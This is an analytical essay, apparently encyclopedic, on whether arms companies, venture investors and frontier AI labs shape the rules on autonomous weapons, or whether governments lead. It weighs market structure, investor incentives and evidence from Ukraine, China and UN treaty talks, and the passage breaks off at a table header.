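# How Defense Industry Incentives Shape Norms for Autonomous Weapons and Military AI

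## The defense market and the rules on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, chiefly to stop incoming missiles or destroy radars, and demand for them is growing. Governments have discussed since 2013 whether and how to restrict them. The companies that build these weapons, and their investors, would lose a market if the weapons were banned and gain one if a military decided it may use a new kind. Scholars, officials and campaigners disagree about whether this financial stake gives the companies much influence over the rules, or whether they mostly build what governments already want.

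### Weapons, control and norms

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, and the US government define autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, although the ICRC wants a treaty on them and the US government does not. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fuller account. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines and some of the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles.

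The Israeli Harpy is a fielded example. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operator chooses where and when to launch it, and the Harpy then detects and destroys a transmitting radar without anyone approving that particular radar as the target. It has had this ability since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon from the start.

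Decision-support software analyses drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence to propose targets, which a person approves or rejects before anyone fires. Palantir, a US software company, sells the US Army AI-enabled software for intelligence analysis and operational decisions, under a contract that grew by $795 million in 2025 (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*). The ICRC leaves such tools outside its definition of autonomous weapons because a person still decides whether to strike. But an officer who has only a few seconds for each proposed target, and no way to check where the proposal came from, can exercise little judgment in approving it.

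"Human control" means the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force. Governments disagree about how much to require. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016, according to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That may well be true, but it also gives whoever interprets the phrase a good deal of discretion.

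Doctrine is a military's official guidance on how it fights and what its forces may do, including policy directives. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, written or unwritten, that actors expect one another to follow. The two can differ, though people often confuse them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that no US rule requires a human to be "in the loop", approving each attack. Officials and world leaders frequently cite such a rule anyway, and some suppliers and users behave as though it existed. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US weapons company founded in 2017, can by some measures carry out a whole mission unaided, from search to strike, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. If armies and manufacturers have come to expect this of each other, it is a norm stricter than US doctrine.

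### A market with one main buyer

An arms company sells at home to a single dominant buyer, the national defense ministry. Economists call this kind of market a monopsony. Purchases follow a procurement cycle in which officials write a requirement for what a new system must do, the legislature votes a budget, the ministry signs a contract, and the military tests the system and then fields it. A company that has built an excellent autonomous drone may be unable to sell it because no official has written a requirement that the drone meets. Foreign customers only partly solve this problem, since a company generally needs an export license from its own government before it can ship weapons abroad.

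In the arms market, the state that makes the rules on how much autonomy a weapon may have also decides how many to buy. Its rules therefore have an unusually large effect on sales, and a change in doctrine can create demand where there was none. Car makers, by comparison, have to comply with safety law, but that law does not determine whether people want cars.

There are also few sellers. The world's hundred largest arms companies earned a record $766 billion from arms in 2025, and the ten largest took 47 percent of it, according to Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues. Concentration is greater in the United States, where six of the 38 American firms in the ranking earned 68 percent of the group's arms revenue. Even so, the American market has more competition than most. According to Perlo-Freeman's *Arms and the state* (2024), which compares arms-industry influence in four Western countries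 and the European Union, the United States has three makers of major combat aircraft, while most countries that produce such aircraft have one.

Defense contracts run for years and sometimes decades, and they bind both sides. Boeing agreed to build the KC-46A tanker aircraft for the US Air Force at a fixed price, then absorbed cost overruns, and the program still suffers from very long delays. The Air Force cannot easily switch suppliers halfway through. The defense market therefore only partly fits the textbook monopsony, in which a single buyer dictates terms. When only one or two suppliers can build a submarine, they know that the ministry needs them to stay in business.

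### What each kind of seller needs

A prime contractor is a large, established arms company that contracts directly with a defense ministry. The biggest is Lockheed Martin, whose arms revenue rose by 2.8 percent in 2025 to $68.3 billion, partly because of demand for missiles and missile-defense interceptors. Such a company needs steady budgets, long programs, and new requirements that call for products similar to those it already makes. Rules on autonomy matter to it but are probably not urgent, because governments would keep buying most of its aircraft and missiles under nearly any rule now under discussion.

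Anduril, by contrast, needs quick contract awards, and it needs the military to believe that future wars will call for the kind of products it makes. Its arms revenue more than doubled in 2025 but was still only $2.0 billion, about 3 percent of Lockheed Martin's. Like other venture-backed defense companies, it raises money from investors who need its valuation to grow fast. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) describes the pressures this creates. A startup goes back to investors every 12 to 18 months, and each time it should be worth more than before. The investors want to sell their stakes within about ten years, and because most of their bets fail, the few that succeed have to grow enormously. A procurement cycle that takes a decade from requirement to fielding is therefore fatal to the business, however good the product. Schwarz argues that when the market does not fit the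 investors' timetable, they try to change it through lobbying, legislation and what she calls mythmaking.

Her argument that investors' needs shape what they will try to do is persuasive. But it does not show that their efforts had an effect, and the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting faster procurement. The two kinds of company are also less distinct than the contrast suggests. Lockheed Martin and RTX, another prime, both run venture funds, and SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) lists RTX and the British prime BAE Systems among the large producers now putting more AI into their products.

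Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, came to the military from outside, with technology funded by civilian customers and investors. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms about the Pentagon as a customer. They found it attractive despite its contract law. They wanted contracts that they could negotiate, that came through promptly, and that let them revise the product during development, whereas traditional defense contracts fix the requirements in advance. Bowne recommended wider use of the other transaction agreement, a US contract type outside the regular federal acquisition rules, which is faster and carries less oversight. His respondents came from AI firms of every size, and he finished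 the work in early 2023, so the findings are only a guide to what frontier labs want.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That figure is a spending ceiling, so it is not directly comparable with the revenue figures for Lockheed Martin and Anduril, but even the full $200 million would be a tenth of what Anduril earned from arms in 2025. At that level of spending, a lab with a large civilian business can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, which Lockheed Martin cannot. However, a lab's civilian customers and employees may object to what the military does with its models, a problem that prime contractors face much less.

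### The rules that companies might shape

Treaties are the most visible kind of rule. The main forum for negotiating them is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. In November 2026 its members put off deciding whether a text on autonomous weapons should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Only governments decide there, so a company that wants to affect the result has to work through a government, usually its own, which makes the company's role hard to see.

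National directives, such as the Pentagon's, are more closely tied to the defense market than treaties are. Some of the officials who write them have worked for arms companies or will do so later. A government can also change a directive much faster than a treaty, and without any other country's consent.

Contract terms are the only kind of rule to which the company itself is a party. A supplier may insist on a usage restriction, which forbids certain uses of its product, while the military may insist on an any-lawful-use term, which allows it to use the product for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such terms, partly over the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. These terms bind only the two parties, but they become a norm if other suppliers and militaries start to expect them.

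Unwritten practice also limits how militaries use autonomous weapons. The ICRC observes that they now typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. No treaty written for autonomous weapons requires these limits, and the ICRC says they are loosening. Manufacturers directly shape this practice because they design the operator's screen and decide whether the weapon waits for the operator's response. They also have some influence over how the weapons are described. After a 2021 UN report on the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked people autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out precision strikes with the Kargu-2. Just Security remarks that contractors tend to describe their products in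 whatever terms win contracts, and the terms buyers prefer can change.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Companies favor the weapons that governments already want, because those are the weapons that sell, so agreement between a company and a defense ministry doesn't show which one influenced the other. If a ministry loosens its directive on autonomous weapons after a drone swarm maker lobbied for the change, the lobbying may have persuaded the ministry. But the ministry may have wanted swarms all along, in which case the company built them because it expected an order and lobbied for a decision that officials had already made. Or both may have drawn the same lesson from the war in Ukraine.

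Perlo-Freeman traces the industry's influence to "a convergence of interests and ideologies" between companies and key people in government. This account is plausible, but it is hard to test, because we would expect the same convergence if the companies had no influence and the two sides had simply shared interests from the start.

Spending figures do not settle the matter either. American arms companies spent $128.3 million on lobbying in 2022. British arms companies make almost no political donations, and professional lobbying seems to be a minor factor there. Yet Perlo-Freeman finds that the industry has strong influence in Britain because it is so embedded in government that he calls it in effect a privately owned branch of the national security state. If he is right, lobbying totals reflect which channel of influence a country's politics favors, and a low total is little evidence that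 the industry's influence is weak. But his description could equally support the opposite view, that the state directs the industry as it would any of its branches.

Better evidence of influence does exist, though each kind has a weakness. If a company pressed for a change before officials showed any interest in it, and the change came afterward, the case for influence is stronger. But this timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a well-connected company hears early what officials are thinking. Documents are stronger evidence, such as a company's submission containing a sentence that reappears in the final directive, or an internal memo in which an official gives the supplier's objection as the reason for dropping a limit. However, much of this material is classified or commercially confidential, and a company that gets what it wants without asking leaves no such documents.

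Comparing countries can separate causes that always occur together within one country. If industry drives the rules, states with large arms industries should take more permissive positions than states that face similar threats but have no arms industry. Such pairs are scarce because threatened states tend to build arms industries. All of Perlo-Freeman's cases have one, but Australia comes close to providing the comparison because it became a significant producer only recently. He finds that the industry's influence there grew rapidly as the industry grew. Australia's political system stayed the same throughout, so this change is stronger evidence than a contrast between Australia and, say, France.

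The most useful cases are those in which commercial and state interests diverge, because the outcome shows which prevailed. Perlo-Freeman notes that members of the congressional armed services committees, on whom the industry concentrates its donations, often order a weapons program to continue when the military service concerned would rather cancel it. The company keeps its sale, but the legislators may have been thinking of jobs in their districts. This example also concerns what the military buys, and linking that to what the military regards as acceptable would require further argument. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a different kind of divergence, with the supplier asking for a limit and the customer resisting. Open conflicts like these are rare and may be unrepresentative, because companies and ministries presumably settle most of their differences privately.

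Views differ on what shapes the rules on autonomous weapons. Schwarz and others who share her view hold that companies and their investors shape the rules to favor what they sell, because their returns depend on it. Others hold that governments decide what they want based on their own assessment of the threat, and that companies build and argue for what governments want. A third view is that norms grow out of use, so that what soldiers and engineers repeatedly do with the weapons becomes acceptable and the written rules change later. Still others maintain that a supplier can set its own limits if it has something the military cannot easily get elsewhere and is willing to lose the sale.

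## The view that industry bends the rules toward what it sells

President Dwight Eisenhower gave this view its terms in his farewell address of January 1961, when he warned of "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the military-industrial complex, his name for the country's large permanent military and the new arms industry that supplied it. Unsought influence is harder to spot than lobbying. A legislator with a missile factory in her district may defend the missile without hearing from its maker, and an officer who hopes for a job in industry may be lenient with a supplier that has offered him nothing.

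Later writers built on the warning, arguing that arms companies' need for sales causes a country to spend and fight more than its security requires. In *Trump is fulfilling Eisenhower's dire prediction about power*, William Hartung writes that Lockheed Martin alone normally receives more money from the Pentagon than the State Department's entire budget. In a 2025 book with Ben Freeman, he argues that military spending on this scale pushes the United States into foreign wars to justify the arsenal, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *William Hartung on the Trillion Dollar War Machine*. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group founded in 1974, makes a similar case about Britain, where it tracks ministers' meetings with arms companies and the officials who later work for them. Perlo-Freeman has worked there as a researcher.

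Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, applies the argument to Silicon Valley in *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). He compares the rush into defense startups to the California Gold Rush, with taxpayers' money as the gold. He expects many of the startups to fail, but he expects the available money to keep growing as long as taxpayers can be persuaded to enlarge the Pentagon's budget.

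Most of this tradition is about how much a country spends and whether it goes to war. Norms on autonomy are a narrower question, since a company can profit from a big budget without caring whether a person approves each strike. Schwarz's 2025 article comes closer to that question because it deals with what investors need to sell and how fast.

### Why venture investors need a different market

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals. According to Schwarz, a fund usually aims to return three to five times the amount invested over about ten years. She reports that about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

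Both numbers come from Dixon (2015), *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*. He took them from the records of Horsley Bridge, which had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. The records cover all kinds of business, and defense may well follow a different pattern.

The fund makes its profit when it sells its stake, either after the startup lists on the stock market, which about 1 percent of startups manage, or when a larger company buys it. An investor whom Schwarz quotes says that a software company may sell for a multiple of 10 or 15, but a defense company normally sells for 1 or 2. He presumably means multiples of yearly revenue, because he adds that a prime contractor's share price suffers if it pays a higher multiple for a startup than its own shares fetch. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, similarly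 puts the defense industry at 2 to 2.5 times revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*). Selling to a prime contractor will therefore rarely earn a fund enough, so the startup has to grow large enough to list.

For example, suppose a fund invests $100 million in 50 defense startups, $2 million in each. Six percent of them, or three companies, must supply 60 percent of everything the fund returns. Suppose also that each $2 million buys a tenth of a startup, which values the company at $20 million, and that the fund's share falls to a twentieth as later investors buy newly issued stock. These ownership shares are illustrative, and the example ignores the fund managers' fees.

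| | Target: 3 times the money | Target: 5 times the money |
|---|---|---|
| Total the fund must return | $300 million | $500 million |
| Part that the three winners supply | $180 million | $300 million |
| Return from each winner | $60 million | $100 million |
| Multiple of the $2 million stake | 30 | 50 |
| Value each winning company must reach | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Growth from the initial $20 million | 60 times | 100 times |

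Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, writes that a defense startup worth backing has to grow 50 to 100 times. The example gives nearly the same range, which over ten years means growth of roughly 51 to 58 percent a year. Schwarz also reports that investors expect the global defense market to grow by 4.4 percent a year until 2030. To grow so much faster than the market, the winners have to take orders away from the primes or get defense ministries to buy things that they did not buy before.

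Low multiples make the task even harder. At 2.5 times revenue, the multiple Stephens gives for the industry, a company worth $1.2 billion needs sales of $480 million a year. Anduril raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $61 billion, which at the same multiple would require about $24 billion in yearly revenue. That is twelve times its arms revenue in 2025 and more than a third of Lockheed Martin's arms revenue.

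### How investors try to create that market

Investors lobby and hire former officials to change how the Pentagon buys, and some, like the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, lead official advisory commissions. They have also backed companies that sued the Pentagon when it shut them out of a competition. But Schwarz focuses most on the stories that investors and founders tell about war.

In these stories, the Pentagon buys too slowly, the prime contractors build the wrong weapons, and software will decide the next war, which will probably be with China and may be soon. A co-founder of the drone maker Shield AI wrote in 2021 that "China is Netflix, the US military is Blockbuster". Schwarz borrows the scholar Mark Howard's idea that such stories create a "value gap", a need that customers did not feel until someone offered to meet it. The predicted crisis only has to seem plausible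 for long enough to bring in contracts and raise valuations, and the early investors may have sold before anyone finds out whether the prediction was right.

The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* partly explains why investors would favor autonomy in particular. It argues that they promote swarms of expendable autonomous drones, and weapons on subscription, because these suit the venture business model, not a military strategy. An army uses up cheap drones and orders more, and it keeps paying for software. If a trained operator has to approve every strike, the number of operators limits how many drones an army can use at once, and so how many it will buy. A looser rule removes that limit, so sellers of swarms have a direct financial interest in norms on autonomy that makers of crewed fighter aircraft mostly lack.

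Schwarz expects several effects on military norms. Armed forces may adopt the startup habit of releasing a product early and correcting it later, even though a weapon's errors can kill people. They may also fund rapid software adoption by taking money from programs with more oversight. She is most alarmed that an industry that needs very fast growth does best during wars, or at least while people expect one. She thinks the industry may therefore help make war seem normal.

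### How far the evidence goes

The financial part of the argument is its strongest, and people who profit from the boom confirm much of it. Stephens told Lazarus that nearly all mid-stage defense startups trade at multiples of 50, 100 or 200, which he called "completely disconnected from reality". He has an interest in saying so, since Anduril competes with many of them. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, conceded in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble" (Garfinkle, 2026, *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*). He warned other founders that a high valuation raises expectations far beyond what a company can deliver. A founder in that position has a strong incentive to press the Pentagon for orders.

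Investors may not need the rules to change. If enough people believe that a market for autonomous weapons is coming, early investors can sell their shares at a profit before it arrives, or even if it never does. Stephens told Garfinkle that a startup can spend millions of dollars a month without a single production contract, and that investors at present hardly seem to mind. While that lasts, investors may make more money by convincing other investors that the market is coming than by getting a directive revised. The pressure on military rules would then be weaker than Schwarz's argument implies, at least until money becomes scarce and startups have to depend on government purchases.

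The argument is weaker when it moves from the industry's motives to their effect on the rules. Schwarz's evidence for that effect consists mainly of similar language and connections between people. A 2022 Pentagon guidebook on prototypes recommends "fail fast, fail cheap". The British government wants to make its army "10x more lethal", and "10x" is investors' slang. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", although she made an exception for the law and the Constitution. She was speaking at an event organized by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm, and may have been adapting her language to her hosts. Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*, also rely on what people say. They open with a remark by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, about using a drone to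 spray analysts who had crossed him, and they treat it as a sign of the whole sector's ethos. Such remarks may reveal attitudes, but they are not evidence of who influenced whom.

Officials also wanted speed before the venture investors came. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained on September 10, 2001, that the Pentagon's regulations were driving businesses away, and Palantir was not founded until 2003. Influence can also run in both directions. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found that in Pentagon calls for research proposals, military priorities steer the researchers while the laboratories' promises shape those priorities.

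Schwarz studies one country during one boom, so a comparison would help, but the obvious ones do not support her argument. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned company, built the radar-hunting Harpy long before venture funds took an interest in such weapons. Ukraine runs an online weapons market, Brave1, where soldiers exchange points for equipment. They earn the points for what they destroy, with 40 for a tank and about a dozen for killing a Russian soldier. Schwarz describes this as an environment in which venture capital thrives, and it probably is, but a country fighting off an invasion has its own reasons to arm its soldiers quickly. Venture capital is evidently not necessary for permissive norms, though it could still make them more likely.

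Most of the changes she documents are to how the Pentagon buys, not to the norms that concern her. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds the same pattern. Companies and investors asked for wider use of other transaction agreements, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these the preferred way to buy software. That is decent evidence of influence over contracts, but a rule on how fast officials may sign a contract differs from a rule on what a weapon may do without a person.

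The closest evidence on restraint comes from *The Business of Military AI*, a study by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. During the same period, industry leaders have taken a larger part in making policy on the buying, testing and oversight of the technologies they sell. Evidence that companies had asked for the cuts would strengthen the case considerably. Without it, a simpler explanation is that an administration hostile to regulation in general made the cuts unprompted.

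Schwarz's article gets some company details wrong. She counts SpaceX among Peter Thiel's ventures, although Elon Musk founded it and Thiel's firm is an investor. She names Palmer Luckey as Anduril's chief executive in one passage and Schimpf, who holds the post, in another. She calls the Defense Innovation Unit a government-backed venture capital enterprise, but it is a Pentagon office that awards contracts to technology companies. These errors don't affect the fund arithmetic, but her accounts of lawsuits and contract values need checking against court records, contracts and company filings.

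Even the size of the boom is uncertain, because analysts disagree about which companies count as defense companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts venture investment in defense technology at about $49 billion for 2025, while Lazarus puts it at $17.9 billion. Schwarz, in *Unicorns for Uniforms*, concedes that venture money is still "small fries" next to the whole defense market, but argues that its influence is out of proportion to its size. This claim about influence may be true, but it is the one that needs proof.

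Schwarz takes a side in this debate as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In *Beware the Hype*, she warns governments that they may lose ethical safeguards if they don't regulate venture investment in defense. The investors and founders who disagree with her have far more money at stake.

### What investors and founders reply

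Founders say the industry they are trying to replace is the complacent, self-serving one. They often begin the story in 1993, when William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to expect deep and lasting cuts. People in the industry now call the dinner the Last Supper. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 companies to five large prime contractors, which together receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that this consolidation cut the military off from commercial innovation.

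The complaint is partly about cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays what the contractor spends and adds a fee, so the contractor has little reason to spend less. Anduril instead paid for development itself and used the finished products to undercut cost-plus rivals, according to Sacra's *The biggest mistake defense startups make*. If that works, the taxpayer gets a cheaper weapon and investors bear the loss when a product fails. Schwarz accepts some of this, allowing that defense might benefit from more agility and that some autonomy may give an army an advantage in combat.

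The reply is a good answer to the charge that startups waste public money, but a poor one to the charge that they loosen norms. Competition rewards whatever the customer wants, and if the customer wants weapons that need fewer operators, five competing drone makers will offer more autonomy than one monopolist would. Venture investors also may not want the competition to last. Thiel and Blake Masters told founders in a 2014 book that "if you're 10x better, you escape competition", and Stephens expects the present boom to leave only "a couple of new credible players", which would be a modest improvement, from an oligopoly of five firms to one of seven.

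Other investors fund autonomy startups because they doubt the incumbents' ability. Dan Gwak, a former Marine who once worked for In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture firm, said in Semafor's *Defense tech is having its moment in Silicon Valley* that he had "full confidence" the prime contractors would not solve autonomy, which for him is the reason to fund a startup. On this account, venture money goes to autonomy because it is hard and the incumbents are bad at it, which would be true even if no one had persuaded the Pentagon to want it.

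The moral reply to this view is that better weapons prevent wars. Stephens says that responsible investment in defense technology is critical to deterring unnecessary wars. Wolfe, an investor at the venture firm Lux, told Fortune (2023) of "a moral imperative" to give an advantage to those doing good work around the world. Another investor said in the same article that his firm would not fund offensive technologies, so the financial incentive evidently leaves investors some room to set their own limits. Schwarz answers that the claims about deterrence are impossible to verify. That may be true, but it also applies to much of what anyone says about future wars, including her fear that the industry will make them more likely. If companies are right about deterrence, their influence is a good thing, but it doesn't follow that they lack influence.

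The record of American startups in Ukraine gives some support to both sides. Toh and Ayoub report that the startups' autonomous drones made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. This fits Schwarz's prediction that investors' need for growth would put flawed products on the market. But Ukraine has made only limited use of the drones. An army fighting for survival quickly learns what works, so companies cannot use stories of urgency to sell it drones that fail. The Pentagon lacks this test in peacetime, so such stories may work better there.

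### Predictions that could fail

If commercial interest drives the norms, national rules on autonomous weapons should loosen in the way companies asked for. A real test needs a rule about the use of force, such as the level of human judgment a weapon requires or the review it must pass before fielding, because everyone already agrees that buying rules have moved in the companies' direction. The companies must also have asked for the change before officials showed any interest in it. The prediction fails if the Pentagon keeps Directive 3000.09 as strict as it is while record sums flow into drone makers, or if it loosens the directive for reasons that officials had set out before any company raised them.

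The view also implies that a country that acquires a large autonomous weapons industry will become less willing to accept binding treaty limits, even if the threats it faces stay the same. The view would be wrong about treaties, though it might still hold for policy made in Washington, if countries with booming drone companies kept supporting a treaty, or if a country's position depended on how close it is to a dangerous neighbor and hardly at all on what its companies make.

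If this view is right, the limits that suppliers set for themselves should not last either. A company that forbids some military uses of its product gives up sales to rivals that forbid none, and its investors will notice. Restrictions should therefore weaken as military revenue grows or as competitors sign contracts without them. Google's decision in 2025 to drop its ban on using its technology for weapons fits this pattern. A supplier that kept its restrictions for years despite losing contracts that matter to its business would be evidence against the view.

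## The view that governments lead and companies follow

Many officials and scholars of arms control attribute autonomous weapons, and the rules on them, mainly to governments' fear of one another rather than to companies. In their view, governments buy the weapons they expect to need in a war and resist limits on them, and companies compete for the orders.

### The buyer can cancel

A ministry that sets a program's requirements can also cancel it. Cancellations are better evidence than orders that governments lead, because the supplier wanted the sale. In February 2024 the US Army ended its program for a new scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, after spending about $2 billion. Bell had been competing to build it against Sikorsky, a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms company. The Army's chief of staff said that the war in Ukraine had changed aerial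 reconnaissance, because drones and satellites now did much of it more cheaply.

The defeat was only partial, however, because in the same announcement the Army promised a long new order of Black Hawk helicopters, which Sikorsky also makes. A ministry that needs its suppliers to survive can apparently cancel a product more easily than it can abandon a company. Congress also often overrules cancellations. Still, if companies controlled what the Army wanted, the Army probably would not have given up a crewed helicopter that two of them were eager to build.

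### Ukraine and China as reasons to buy

Officials who defend autonomy usually begin with Ukraine. Pilots there fly small attack drones by radio, steering by the video the drones send back. Jamming breaks that link, often just before the drone reaches its target. The drone may still hit if its software can lock onto a vehicle and finish the approach. Because a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. But an engineer who has built such software will naturally consider letting it choose the vehicle too.

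Large numbers of drones create a similar pressure. Russia launched more than 800 at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025, and a defender who must approve every interception may not have time to stop them all. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers a UN-sponsored forum in June 2025 where Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, said that militaries facing very fast or very large attacks need computers to help them respond. He did not think it would be easy to keep the choice of targets under human control.

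Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because this one included artificial intelligence. He said he expected drones to attack people before long with no human involved, and he asked for global rules on AI in weapons. A country fighting a larger neighbor has reason to seek such rules even while it wants the weapons for itself, because it also wants to keep them from the enemy.

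Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which jammers cannot interrupt and which keeps the pilot in control. The fiber is only a partial substitute for autonomy because it limits the drone's range and can snag. Even so, the threat of jamming better explains why Ukraine needed a drone that works under jamming than why the drone should pick its own targets.

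The American case rests mainly on China. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post in 2024 that if China invaded Taiwan, he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems to give other forces about a month to arrive. In a July 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year, while American units lacked the small armed drones that modern war requires. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

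The best reason to think that demand for autonomous weapons comes from the state is that China's military buildup would worry American admirals even if Anduril did not exist. But the rivalry with China does not settle how much autonomy the American response needs, and to judge that, officials depend a good deal on what companies tell them is possible.

### Governments that resist limits, whoever makes the weapons

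At the CCW conference in November 2026, the United States favored voluntary norms over a treaty. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that Russia also cited its own earlier paper, which asked that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Stanciuc reports that, according to European diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Several of these countries have a hostile neighbor or are already at war. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, put the number of outright opponents at only about a dozen.

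Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Panama has no army, and Ireland and New Zealand do not expect an invasion. But all three also have little arms industry, so their support fits the commercial explanation as well as it fits the state-interest view. Brazil is more informative because it has a substantial arms industry and no neighbor it greatly fears. It wants a treaty, as the state-interest view would lead us to expect.

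The clearest case of governments leading involves an older weapon, the antipersonnel mine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty that bans these mines, citing Russia as the reason. The treaty had forbidden companies in those countries to make them, so staying in it threatened no existing business.

Other European governments fit these explanations less well. In October 2026 France, Germany and Italy joined a call by 50 states for a strict mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. All three have large arms industries, which counts against the commercial explanation. But they also belong to an alliance that is rearming against Russia, so if fear of an enemy determined governments' positions, they should have been wary of limits. By the end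 of the conference Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. They may have been seeking a compromise that Russia could accept, or they may have had limited enthusiasm from the start.

### Russia and China as a test

Russia and the United States wanted much the same result on legal rules for AI weapons, although Russia owns most of its arms industry and the United States buys from private companies. If private profit made governments permissive, states that own their arms industries should be more willing to accept limits. Yet Russia, whose largest arms group, Rostec, is a state corporation, did more than any other government to stop negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the last night of the conference. Russia reportedly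 objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty, and he blames Washington as well as Moscow.

China's big arms makers, such as Norinco and the aircraft group AVIC, also belong to the state, but China has taken a different position. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition was so narrow that few armies would want the weapons it covered. They had to be impossible to stop after launch and able to learn to do things their makers did not expect, and they had to meet several other conditions. According to Digital Watch, Peixi Xu, a Chinese professor who does not speak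 for his government, said at the 2025 forum that China was ready to accept binding prohibitions if the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to a total ban. China gives up very little by making such an offer as long as the others refuse. Still, its position suggests that the ownership of a country's arms makers is a poor guide to what its government says in Geneva.

This test is weaker than it looks because state-owned arms producers have no private shareholders, but their managers still want orders, jobs and influence. Dmitry Ustinov, for example, oversaw Soviet arms production for decades before becoming defense minister in 1976, a move from industry to government that involved no private company. Russia is therefore good evidence against the idea that permissive positions require venture investors, but much weaker evidence against the broader idea that arms producers influence the state.

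### When arms control has worked

If governments decide according to their security, the history of arms control should show which limits they accept. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examine cases from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He and Lamberth count a limit as successful only if it restrains what states actually do.

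"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" attributes the success of limits on weapons to desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its perceived military value, though military value usually matters more. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it in combat and check that others do, and on how many states must take part. Autonomous weapons fall short on most of these conditions.

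| Condition | Past case from Scharre and Lamberth | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
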